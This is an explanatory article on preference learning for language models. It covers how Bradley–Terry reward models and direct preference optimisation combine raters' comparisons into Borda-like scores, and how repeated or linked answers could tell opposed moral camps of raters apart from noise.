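# Moral disagreement in preference learning: representing several preference modes and what aggregation discards

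## How models learn from comparisons, and what a preference mode is

Preference learning trains a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. The raters who supply these judgements do not always agree, and on moral questions they may divide into camps with opposed views. Standard training still gives each response a single score, so the way it combines the judgements determines whose view the finished model will express, often without anyone having chosen that outcome.

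### From comparisons to a trained policy

A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as raters. The raters first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The result was the base model, which is the model before any training on preferences. For each prompt, a rater then ranked four to nine responses. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons.

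The next step is to fit a reward model: a learned function that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one number, $r(x,y)$. To connect such numbers with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

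Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these predictions.

Developers then look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the response that the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one the rater passed over, they minimise the loss

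$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The loss is small when chosen responses score well above rejected ones and large when they score below them. Suppose there are only two responses and 60 of 100 raters prefer the first. No single gap between the scores fits every rater's choice, but the loss is lowest when the first response scores $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, higher than the second, because the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is then exactly 60%. So for a single pair the reward model reproduces the win rate, the share of raters who prefer one response to the other. With more responses, the same scores must fit many pairs at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under idealised conditions, these scores rank responses by average win rate (the Borda score).

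In the last step developers train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Writing $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the base model, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy produces. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution over responses is from the base model's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the base model would rarely produce. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the base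 model.

The training objective penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model because a reward model is accurate only on the sort of responses that raters compared, and a policy free to maximise the score could end up with odd responses that score well for bad reasons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty helps to keep answers varied and stops the policy from settling on a single high-reward answer. The paper's own method, direct preference optimisation, merges the last two steps. Since the objective has an exact solution, one can rewrite the reward in terms of the policy and fit the policy to the comparisons directly.

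### Noise, spread and separate clusters

This procedure doesn't take into account who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that affects a rater's judgement but isn't given to the reward model. Obvious examples are the rater's identity and random error in the rater's estimate of how good a response is, and in their formal model both affect the data in the same way. When raters disagree, the usual practice is to assume error. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to model training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard methods as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one common truth.

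Agreement rates alone cannot confirm that assumption. The raters who supplied the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, on prompts that were mostly everyday writing and question-answering tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters in the training groups and 69.6% for the group left out. The small drop suggests that the reward models did not just learn the quirks of particular people. It is not much evidence against the existence of camps with different preferences, because if every group contains roughly the same mixture of camps, a model fitted to that mixture will do about equally well on any group.

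When 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, the split could come from quite different populations. All raters may share a slight preference for A but choose noisily because the call is close, each picking A six times in ten. Their views may instead vary by degrees: if the strength of their preference for A is spread evenly from −2 (well on B's side) to +3 (well on A's), the three fifths above zero choose A. Or raters may form two clusters, with 60% close to +2, 40% close to −2 and hardly anyone in between. Each comparison records only which response a rater chose, so a tally of 60 to 40 fits all three cases equally well.

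We can picture each rater as a point in the space of possible preferences, whose coordinates are the values the rater puts on the available responses. A preference mode is a region of this space where many raters cluster, separated from other clusters by a region with few raters. Only the population with two clusters has two preference modes. A camp is the group of raters who share one mode.

The idea has a precedent in research on political opinion. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine meanings of polarisation. Spread is the distance between the most extreme opinions, and dispersion is how widely opinions scatter overall. Neither requires dividing people into groups. For the senses that do, one option in the paper is to define the groups from the histogram of opinions, using the "basins of attraction" between its local peaks, so that each person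 belongs to the peak on whose slopes their opinion lies. Groups defined this way need not match sex, region or party.

Variance can fall even when a population becomes more divided. Mehlhaff (2023), in *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization*, simulated two loose groups lying close together, and then two groups with nearly the same average positions whose members kept much closer to those averages. The second pair is more clustered, but the variance falls from 8.3 to 4.3. Mehlhaff's alternative measure, the share of total variance that lies between the groups, rises from 0.50 to 0.94.

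Research on offensive and toxic language has run into the same problem with graded ratings. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) describe an April Fools' joke about Donald Trump and fake news that three raters marked 0 (not offensive) and three marked 2 (offensive), with nobody choosing 1. They propose an index that captures this dip in the middle and is highest when half the raters choose the low end of the scale and half the high end. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use a measure that also depends on a dip. It is the largest step back up in the histogram as one moves away from the tallest bar.

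Work in this area often distinguishes only between noise and signal. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label, such as lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes, and counts disagreement that comes from raters' personal beliefs as signal. This distinction is sensible but too coarse here, because it counts both a broad spread of convictions and a split between two opposed camps as signal. A compromise that suits the first population may be useless to the second.

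The definition of a mode leaves room for judgement because it does not specify how deep the dip between clusters must be. With five or six raters per item, a dip can easily arise by chance.

### Why moral questions may split raters

Psychological research gives some reason to expect separate clusters, especially on moral questions. Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, review experiments in which participants judged everyday actions, such as recycling, in either moral or practical terms. Moral judgements of the same actions were faster and more extreme, and participants were more willing to apply them to everybody. Strong moral convictions also make people less willing to weigh costs and benefits or to compromise. These effects would tend to leave fewer judgements in the middle of the scale, but they produce two modes only where people start out on different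 sides. If nearly everyone approves of recycling, moral framing just sharpens a single mode.

Actual moral choices show something like this. The Moral Machine is an online experiment about whom a runaway car should spare. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, mainly study the choices language models make in such dilemmas, but they also fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry orderings to human answers. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, does nearly the reverse and protects doctors and executives at their expense. A third has the remaining 15%. An aggregate ranking hides these differences. The components may not correspond to separate groups of people, though, because the fitted weights are shares of comparisons, not of people. A person who wavers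 between two principles from one dilemma to the next would look the same in this model as two people who each hold firmly to one.

A survey that kept each person's answers together found a less clear division. Aydogan, Arslan and Teke (2026), in *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Euthanasia in Türkiye*, put eleven contested statements to 250 physicians and sorted them into classes by their patterns of response. One class, 52.4% of the sample, was largely in favour of euthanasia, and another, 20.3%, was largely opposed. The remaining 27.4% were mostly undecided, although a simple split into two camps would leave almost no one in the middle. The physicians were volunteers recruited through social media, so these shares can't be generalised to the profession. The analysis also compared only solutions with two to six classes, so it could not have found a single class. Responses also varied considerably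 with the wording of the question. While 53.2% agreed with legalisation for terminally ill patients, only 18.4% agreed with euthanasia for competent patients in general. Camps that are clear on one moral question may look quite different on a related one.

### Two populations with the same comparisons

An invented example can help track what each stage of training does to opposed views. Suppose a prompt asks whether doctors should be allowed to help a terminally ill patient die. Response A is a firm yes, B is a firm no, and C is a qualified answer in between. Camp 1 contains 60% of raters and ranks the responses A, C, B, while Camp 2 contains the other 40% and ranks them B, C, A. Each rater values their favourite response at 1 and their least favourite at 0 and, given any two responses, always picks the one they value more.

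In version one of the example, both camps value C at 0.8, so it is a compromise that everyone would be fairly content with. Both camps value C at only 0.2 in version two, so neither would be satisfied with it.

| | Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C, version one | Value of C, version two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 1 | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Camp 2 | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

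The raters now compare the responses in pairs. Camp 1 picks A over both B and C, while camp 2 picks the other response each time, so A wins both comparisons with 60%. Between C and B, camp 1 picks C and camp 2 picks B, so C wins with 60%. These results depend only on the value of C lying between 0 and 1, so both versions produce exactly the same comparisons.

Even an unlimited number of comparisons of this kind would not distinguish the two versions. Recording who made each comparison would reveal the two camps and their rankings, but a ranking does not show how far C lies below a rater's favourite. The value of C is therefore not identifiable from such data.

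This result depends on the assumption that raters always pick what they value more. If each rater instead hesitated as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with the values in the table as that rater's scores, A would beat C only 45% of the time in version one but 59% in version two, because raters in camp 1 would often choose C when they liked it nearly as much as A. Hesitation therefore carries information about strength of preference. The assumption is an idealisation, but raters may hesitate least on moral prompts if moral judgements are as quick and extreme as Decety and colleagues describe.

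## Telling separate moral camps from noise in rating data

More anonymous comparisons of A and B on the assisted-dying prompt would make the 60% win rate more precise, but they would not show whether the 40% who chose B hold a firm view or answered by chance. That requires different data, such as a second judgement from the same person, which few preference datasets contain.

### What a single anonymous choice leaves open

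Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what can be learned from one forced choice per rater. In their model, a rater who sees a pair prefers A, prefers B, or prefers neither. "Neither" covers ties, refusals and pairs that the rater finds impossible to compare. These reactions are coded as +1, −1 and 0, and a rater who has no preference but must choose is assumed to toss a fair coin. Each rater's average reaction over many showings of the same pair is $m$. Someone who always prefers A has $m=1$, while someone who prefers A six times in ten and B four times in ten has $m=0.2$.

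Three numbers describe the raters as a whole. The average of $m$ across raters, $\mu$, is the direction in which they lean. The variance of $m$ across raters, $\tau$, is their persistent disagreement, the part that would remain however often everyone answered. The share of reactions that are 0 is $\alpha$. Since the share of raters who choose A is $(1+\mu)/2$, anonymous forced choices fix $\mu$. Saravanan and colleagues proved that they fix nothing else. Every combination of the other two numbers that satisfies

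$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

produces the same data.

A win rate of 60% means $\mu=0.2$, which is consistent with very different populations. With $\tau=0$ and $\alpha=0$, all raters are alike and each picks A six times in ten. With $\tau=0.96$, there are two groups, one that always picks A and one that always picks B. And $\alpha$ could be as high as 0.8, in which case one rater in five prefers A, nobody prefers B, and everyone else picks at random (20% plus half of 80% makes 60%). A developer would probably want to respond differently in each case, by averaging out the noise, by providing for both groups, or by asking raters what they found wrong with the choice. But any statistical test for telling two of these populations apart using only anonymous forced choices will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them.

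The assumption that raters with no preference choose by flipping a fair coin is optimistic. If they tended to pick the longer response, or the one on the left, even $\mu$ would no longer measure which response people prefer.

### Asking the same rater twice

Repeating the question to the same rater recovers $\tau$. Take two answers $Y$ and $Y'$, each +1 or −1. Their product is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is $(1-\mathbb{E}[YY'])/2$. Two different raters answer independently, which makes the average product $\mu^2$. For one rater who answers twice, the average product is that rater's $m^2$, and across all raters $m^2$ averages $\mu^2+\tau$. Subtracting one chance of disagreement from the other gives

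$$D_{\text{different raters}}-D_{\text{same rater}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2}-\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

So the amount by which people disagree with one another more than with themselves is half the persistent variance.

In the example, two different raters disagree about A and B with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If the raters form the two camps, nobody changes their answer when asked again, so the gap between the rate at which raters disagree with each other and the rate at which they contradict themselves is 0.48 − 0 = 0.48. If they are a single population in which each rater picks A at random 60% of the time, they contradict themselves as often as they disagree with each other, and the gap is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Distinguishing the two cases doesn't take much data, since among twenty raters who answer twice, we would expect no changed answers in the first case and about ten in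 the second.

Finer distinctions require more data. Saravanan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for sorting questions into those where a developer should average out noise, personalise, or ask further. The sorting depends on whether $\tau$ and $\alpha$ exceed chosen thresholds. If both numbers lie at least 0.1 from their thresholds, the worst-case bound is about 15,000 repeated answers and 61,000 anonymous ones to sort a single question correctly with 95% confidence. In their simulations, which used clearly separated cases, 512 anonymous answers per question and at most 64 of each richer kind were enough. Repeated answers alone did not separate noise from hidden ties, and an abstention button alone did not separate noise from conviction. Sorting all three cases required both. The simulated raters obeyed the model's assumptions, so the results confirm the arithmetic but aren't evidence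 about how people behave.

Comparing a rater's two answers to the same question assumes that the answers are independent apart from the rater's stable leaning. This assumption is weak with real people, because raters who remember their first answer, or who want to look consistent, will repeat it even when it was close to random. Their consistency then overstates their conviction. A longer interval between the answers reduces the problem but gives people time to change their minds for good reasons.

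A large gap also isn't enough to show that raters form separate camps. In the earlier example, strength of preference for A spreads evenly from −2 to +3. If these raters always choose what they value more, they never change their answers, and the gap is 0.48, the same as for two clusters. If they hesitate as the Bradley–Terry model describes, the gap is about 0.15 for the even spread and 0.28 for clusters at +2 and −2, but a wider even spread would also reach 0.28. Repeating a question can therefore show how firmly raters hold their preferences, but not whether few of them fall in the middle.

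### Linking answers to different questions

Raters whose firm rankings are scattered can still look like two camps in the data. Suppose every rater has a fixed ranking of the three responses about assisted dying, and all six possible rankings occur: 30% of raters rank them A, C, B; 10% A, B, C; 20% C, A, B; 10% C, B, A; 20% B, A, C; and 10% B, C, A. A beats B with 30 + 10 + 20 = 60%, A beats C with 30 + 10 + 20 = 60%, and C beats B with 30 + 20 + 10 = 60%. These are the same win rates as in the two-camp example. The repeat test also gives the same result for both populations, because every rater repeats their earlier answers.

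The difference shows when the same rater is asked to choose between A and C and then between C and B. The last column of the table adds a population with no fixed views, in which every rater picks the option that 60% of answers favour 60% of the time.

| Answers from one rater | Two camps | Scattered rankings | Coin-flippers at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C, and C over B | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| A over C, and B over C | 0% | 30% | 24% |
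| C over A, and C over B | 0% | 30% | 24% |
| C over A, and B over C | 40% | 10% | 16% |

In the two-camp population, a rater's answer to one comparison perfectly predicts their answer to the other. Nobody in either camp ranks the compromise C first or last, but 30% of the scattered raters rank it first and 30% rank it last. About fifty raters would be enough to distinguish 60% from 30% in the top row. However, a standard reward model receives the comparisons one at a time, so the row totals don't affect its training.

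Asking each rater to pick the best of all three responses also works here. A rater ranks A above C above B exactly when they prefer C to B but C is not their overall favourite, so the share with that ranking is the share who prefer C to B minus the share who pick C as best. In both populations, 60% prefer C to B. Nobody in the two camps picks C as best, so the share with that ranking is 60 − 0 = 60%. In the scattered population 30% pick C, so the share is 60 − 30 = 30%. The same subtraction gives the share of each of the six rankings.

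### How far the general proofs reach

A real prompt has countless possible responses, so researchers have looked for assumptions under which a few answers per person would still determine the preferences of the whole population. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) represent each response by an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a language model, and each rater by a list of weights of the same length. A response's value to a rater is the sum of its numbers multiplied by the rater's weights. Each rater is then a point in space, and each comparison between two responses divides the raters with a plane through the origin. A response's win rate is the share of raters on its side of the plane.

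One comparison per rater is enough to find the average weights, at least if each rater's weights form a vector of length one and the researchers can choose pairs of responses whose features differ in any direction. It isn't enough to find how the weights vary between raters. If half the raters share one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights, every pair of responses splits them 50–50, whatever the weights are. A population divided over euthanasia would therefore produce the same data as one divided over the length of answers.

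Two comparisons per rater, however, determine the entire cloud. In the divided population, for example, a rater's answers to two questions about euthanasia would match, while their answers to two questions about length would not. In general, one answer per rater is enough to determine the average of any product of an odd number of weights. Products of an even number of weights, including the products of two that measure spread, can be split into two odd products, so their averages require two answers from the same person. Ge and colleagues also show that one graded answer per rater would be enough if raters reported only preferences stronger than some fixed threshold. This requires more control over the pairs and assumes that "strongly prefer" means the same strength of preference to everyone.

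*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reaches a similar result for raters whose choices vary randomly according to the Bradley–Terry model. According to Halpern and colleagues' summary of both sets of proofs, one comparison per rater is not enough to distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, but two are enough under mild structural conditions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit on methods that minimise an average loss, which is how developers fit reward models. Without information about who answered, no such method can reliably estimate how much the gap between two responses' scores varies across raters.

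Best-of-three choices also help in the model from *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that the values raters put on responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve in several dimensions. The paper shows that best-of-three choices determine how these values are correlated, whereas infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pairwise choices. If all responses have the same average value, for instance, every pair splits 50–50 regardless of which responses the same people tend to like. Knowing the correlations makes it possible to predict a person's later choices from earlier ones. But a normal distribution has only one peak, so fitting one cannot show that the raters' values have two.

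When there are four responses, choices among three at a time can also fail completely to separate camps. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) describes two populations that look the same in every three-way ranking. In one, half the people rank four items a, b, c, d and the other half b, a, d, c. In the other, the halves rank them b, a, c, d and a, b, d, c. Everyone in the first population who prefers a to b also prefers c to d, while in the second they all prefer d to c. Asking one person both questions would therefore show which population they came from. This case matters most for moral camps, because members of a camp are usually supposed to agree on more than one question.

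*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous comparisons can be enough to tell two groups apart. If the population consists of exactly two groups, each following its own Bradley–Terry model over at least five items, the win rates alone almost always determine both groups' scores and sizes. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a population drawn at random would practically never be one.

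This makes some claims in the literature look too strong. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization...*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that when subgroups hold conflicting preferences, anonymous comparisons cannot identify the groups' sizes and preferences at any sample size. Its evidence includes a simulation of two groups with opposed preferences over five attributes. A single reward model fitted to both groups shrank to nearly zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the combined win rates but 0.06 to 0.07 on the groups' own preferences, about eight times as much. As the groups grew more diverse, the ratio of the two errors rose from 1.08 to 4.32. The simulation shows that a single reward can fit the combined data well while misrepresenting both groups, but it doesn't show that a model with two groups would fail on the same data.

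The 2022 proof is less useful in practice than it seems. One exception it does not cover is two equally large groups with exactly opposite scores, because every win rate is then 50%. Populations close to that exception have win rates close to 50%, and distinguishing them would take far more comparisons than anyone collects. The proof also depends on exactly how raters hesitate. Most importantly, it assumes that two groups exist, which is what is in doubt.

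### What the preference datasets contain

Few datasets were designed to separate moral camps from noise, but some keep the individual ratings that most developers discard. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained these ratings for two datasets of requests, mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

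The researchers then read samples of these pairs and looked for causes of disagreement, allowing several per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% of pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, prompts that allowed more than one reading to 20% and 22%, and outright errors in a response to 14% and 24%. Disagreements that might be moral were rarer. In MultiPref, 16% of the pairs involved refusals on safety grounds and 20% involved two different ways of refusing, but both figures were zero in HelpSteer2. If raters in these datasets form camps, many of the camps probably differ over how long an answer should be.

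Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and not mistakes. That is plausible, but their method can't quite establish it, because someone who looks for a reason why raters disagreed about two responses will usually find one, even if some of the raters were inattentive. The team's own agreement on the causes was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Four answers from four people also can't pass the repeat test. Raters who each choose at random, with a 60% chance of picking one response, produce two-against-two splits in about 35% of cases, and so do raters drawn from two firm camps of 60% and 40%. MultiPref's tie option does provide part of what the abstention test requires, and its "significant" label resembles the graded answer that Ge and colleagues analyse.

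Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and examined their scores on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For a model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap between the two responses was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. The gap was 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 where raters had significantly preferred opposite responses, so the model scored the most divided pairs more like clear wins than ties. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's made Bradley–Terry models less confident overall. In MultiPref, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the winner fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. But these models still failed to separate contested pairs from agreed ones.

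Another way to look for camps is to compare social groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. On average, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

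However, raters within each of these groups disagreed too much for the groups to count as separate moral camps. Ali and colleagues also measured agreement about toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White and 0.44 among Black raters, and 0.38 among both men and women. Knowing someone's politics or sex therefore tells you little about how they will rate a particular response. Two broad, overlapping distributions with slightly different centres would produce the same pattern.

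The study's 85.3% disagreement rate is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it counts any difference on the five-point scale and about three people rated each response. Three raters who each chose at random between two neighbouring points would differ 75% of the time. With so few raters per response, we can't see the shape of the distribution or tabulate how a large group answered the same two questions. Ali and colleagues do show that discarding disagreement has consequences, since the models they trained on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on the majority's rating. But keeping every rating preserves information about a broad spread as well as about two camps, so this result isn't evidence for one over the other.

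Forced choices can also make people look more opposed than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts drawn from contentious local discussions. Models were meant to write three responses to each prompt, one agreeing, one disagreeing and one balanced, though they did not always do so. Three people judged each prompt, marking every response as acceptable or not. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses each had majority approval. Keeping only the most popular response would discard the others that most raters accepted.

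Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If every judgement had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of approval, two or more responses would have reached a majority on about 80% of prompts, which is almost exactly what happened. This result could therefore arise without the coexisting cultural viewpoints that Chua and colleagues infer from it. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for those viewpoints, since some defend a rejected response from a coherent local perspective. The design does show the value of letting people accept more than one answer. A forced comparison would count someone who finds both A and B acceptable as an opponent of one of them.

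Larger datasets improve on some of these limits. PRISM, which Chua and colleagues cite for its finding that preferences depend on the person and the context, covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries. It keeps each person's answers together, but participants held their own conversations with the models, so few of them judged the same responses. That makes it hard to calculate how often two people disagree on the same question, and even harder to calculate how often one person's answer changes when the question is repeated. DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, collects many ratings of the same conversation and, as Ali and colleagues put it, treats disagreement as a signal. A dip in the middle of the ratings would therefore be visible, and answers can be linked across conversations for raters who judged many of the same ones. But each person rates a conversation only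 once, so the data can't show how consistent a rater's judgments of the same conversation are.

These tests can separate the camps only if the responses differ enough for the camps to rate them differently. The study behind the Community Alignment dataset compared 15,000 people in five countries with 21 language models and, according to Ali and colleagues' summary, found that the models' responses varied much less than the people's preferences. If every response to the assisted-dying prompt is a cautious variant of C, supporters and opponents of legalisation have nothing to disagree about, and repeated or linked answers won't reveal their views. The study proposes ways of sampling more varied responses, which could reveal the camps, but telling them from scatter would still require several answers per person.

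### Verdicts on moral questions

Asking people moral questions directly avoids the distraction of length and formatting. The best-known collection of answers comes from "The Moral Machine Experiment", which gathered roughly 40 million decisions about a runaway car. It averaged the decisions within each country and sorted the countries into three clusters, called Western, Eastern and Southern. These are clusters of averages, so they don't necessarily correspond to three moral camps. Suppose two countries contain the same two camps, split 60 to 40 in one and 40 to 60 in the other. Their averages would differ, so they might land in different clusters even though each country contains both camps. The same two averages could also come from two countries where everyone holds moderate views, which lean slightly further one way in the second country.

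Individual decisions could be more informative than country averages. A Moral Machine session has thirteen dilemmas, so one can check whether a person who spares children in one dilemma also does so in the next. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture model to separate decisions. Fitting it to all of each person's decisions together would show whether the model's two opposed orderings belong to separate camps of people.

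National surveys have a similar limitation. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians by the Merdeka Center, a polling organisation, in which 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. This is a real division on a moral and political question, and it is clearly related to region and ethnicity. But with only two options, a mild leaning and a deep conviction count the same, and a substantial minority of Malay respondents did not support the privileges.

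Of the studies considered so far, the survey of Turkish physicians by Aydogan and colleagues comes closest to showing separate modes, because it linked each person's answers across several statements. The result is still open to doubt because the undecided group was large and the grouping was not compared with a single class. The rest of the evidence shows that people differ, that many of the differences are probably stable, and that the averages of social groups are some distance apart. It is compatible with camps on particular questions but does not establish them.

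A small study could establish whether raters form two separate moral camps. A hundred people might judge the same ten moral prompts, each with firm responses on both sides and a compromise. They could call a tie and would grade the strength of each preference. The study would repeat some of the questions a few weeks later. If people kept their answers, the answers formed two consistent sets, and few of the graded preferences fell near the middle, that would be good evidence of two camps.

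## How a single reward combines opposed raters

Standard training merges all raters' preferences into one score per response, even when the dataset records two clearly separated camps. These scores follow average win rates, a theorem that describes the result exactly and has a short proof.

### Why the scores follow average win rates

Take one prompt with several responses. Suppose that raters compare every pair equally often and that the fit may give each response any score at all. Let $p(y\succ z)$ be the win rate of $y$ over $z$. At the lowest point of the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each score $r(y)$ is zero, which works out as

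$$\sum_{z\neq y} p(y\succ z)\;=\;\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The left side adds up the win rates that $y$ actually achieved, and the right side adds up the ones that the scores predict. Now add ½ to both sides, as though each response also drew against itself. The right side becomes $f(r(y))$, where

$$f(t)=\sum_{z}\sigma\big(t-r(z)\big)$$

and the sum covers all the responses, including $y$. This function is the same for every response and always increases with $t$. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when its win rates add up to more, which means when its Borda score is higher. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores. The penalty puts another increasing term on the right side, so the ranking stays the same.

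Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and credit Anderson and colleagues (2009) with the ranking result in nearly its present form. Zermelo assumed that the data followed the Bradley–Terry model. The proof above doesn't use that assumption, so it applies no matter how the disagreement arose.

In the assisted-dying example, the firm yes (A) wins 60% of its comparisons with the firm no (B) and 60% with the compromise (C). C wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 60% with B, for an average of 50%. The table lists the resulting scores next to each response's average utility, which is the average value raters put on it.

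| | Borda score | Fitted reward | Average utility, version one | Average utility, version two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (firm yes) | 0.6 | +0.27 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C (compromise) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B (firm no) | 0.4 | −0.27 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In version one, C has the highest average utility, but the reward model ranks A first. In version two, the reward model correctly ranks A first but places C above B, although B's average utility is twice C's.

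The rewards don't reproduce the win rates either. A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B 60% of the time each, but the rewards predict 63% for the first pair and 57% for the other two. On a single scale, A's lead over B has to equal A's lead over C plus C's lead over B, so the three predicted rates can't all be 60%.

A developer who sees only the three rewards cannot tell who disagreed, how strongly, or whether the middle answer pleases both camps or neither. The same rewards could also come from a population with no camps. If all raters shared the same mild preferences, with scores of 0.27, 0 and −0.27, and chose between answers with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, the Borda scores and fitted rewards would be the same.

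### When the ranking misses average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this problem using a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they prefer answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. If reading about the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%, mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units but wins only 20% of comparisons.

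This result can also occur without a strongly affected minority. In another of their examples, 60% of raters value response P at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value Q at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values S at 2. The average utilities are 6 for P, 2.8 for Q and 2 for S, and in every pair a majority of raters prefers the response with the higher average. But Q beats S 90% of the time, which raises Q's Borda score to 65%, while P beats each of the others 60% of the time and so scores 60%. The reward model therefore ranks Q first, although Q's average utility is less than half of P's.

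Changing the fitting method cannot solve the problem in general. In one hypothetical population, half of the raters value P 3 units more than Q and the other half value it 1 unit less, so P is better on average by 1 unit. In a second population, half value P 1 unit more than Q and half value it 3 units less, so Q is better on average by 1 unit. Both populations split 50–50 when they compare P with Q. Any method that uses only the comparisons must give the same ranking for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method based on such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, however much data it has.

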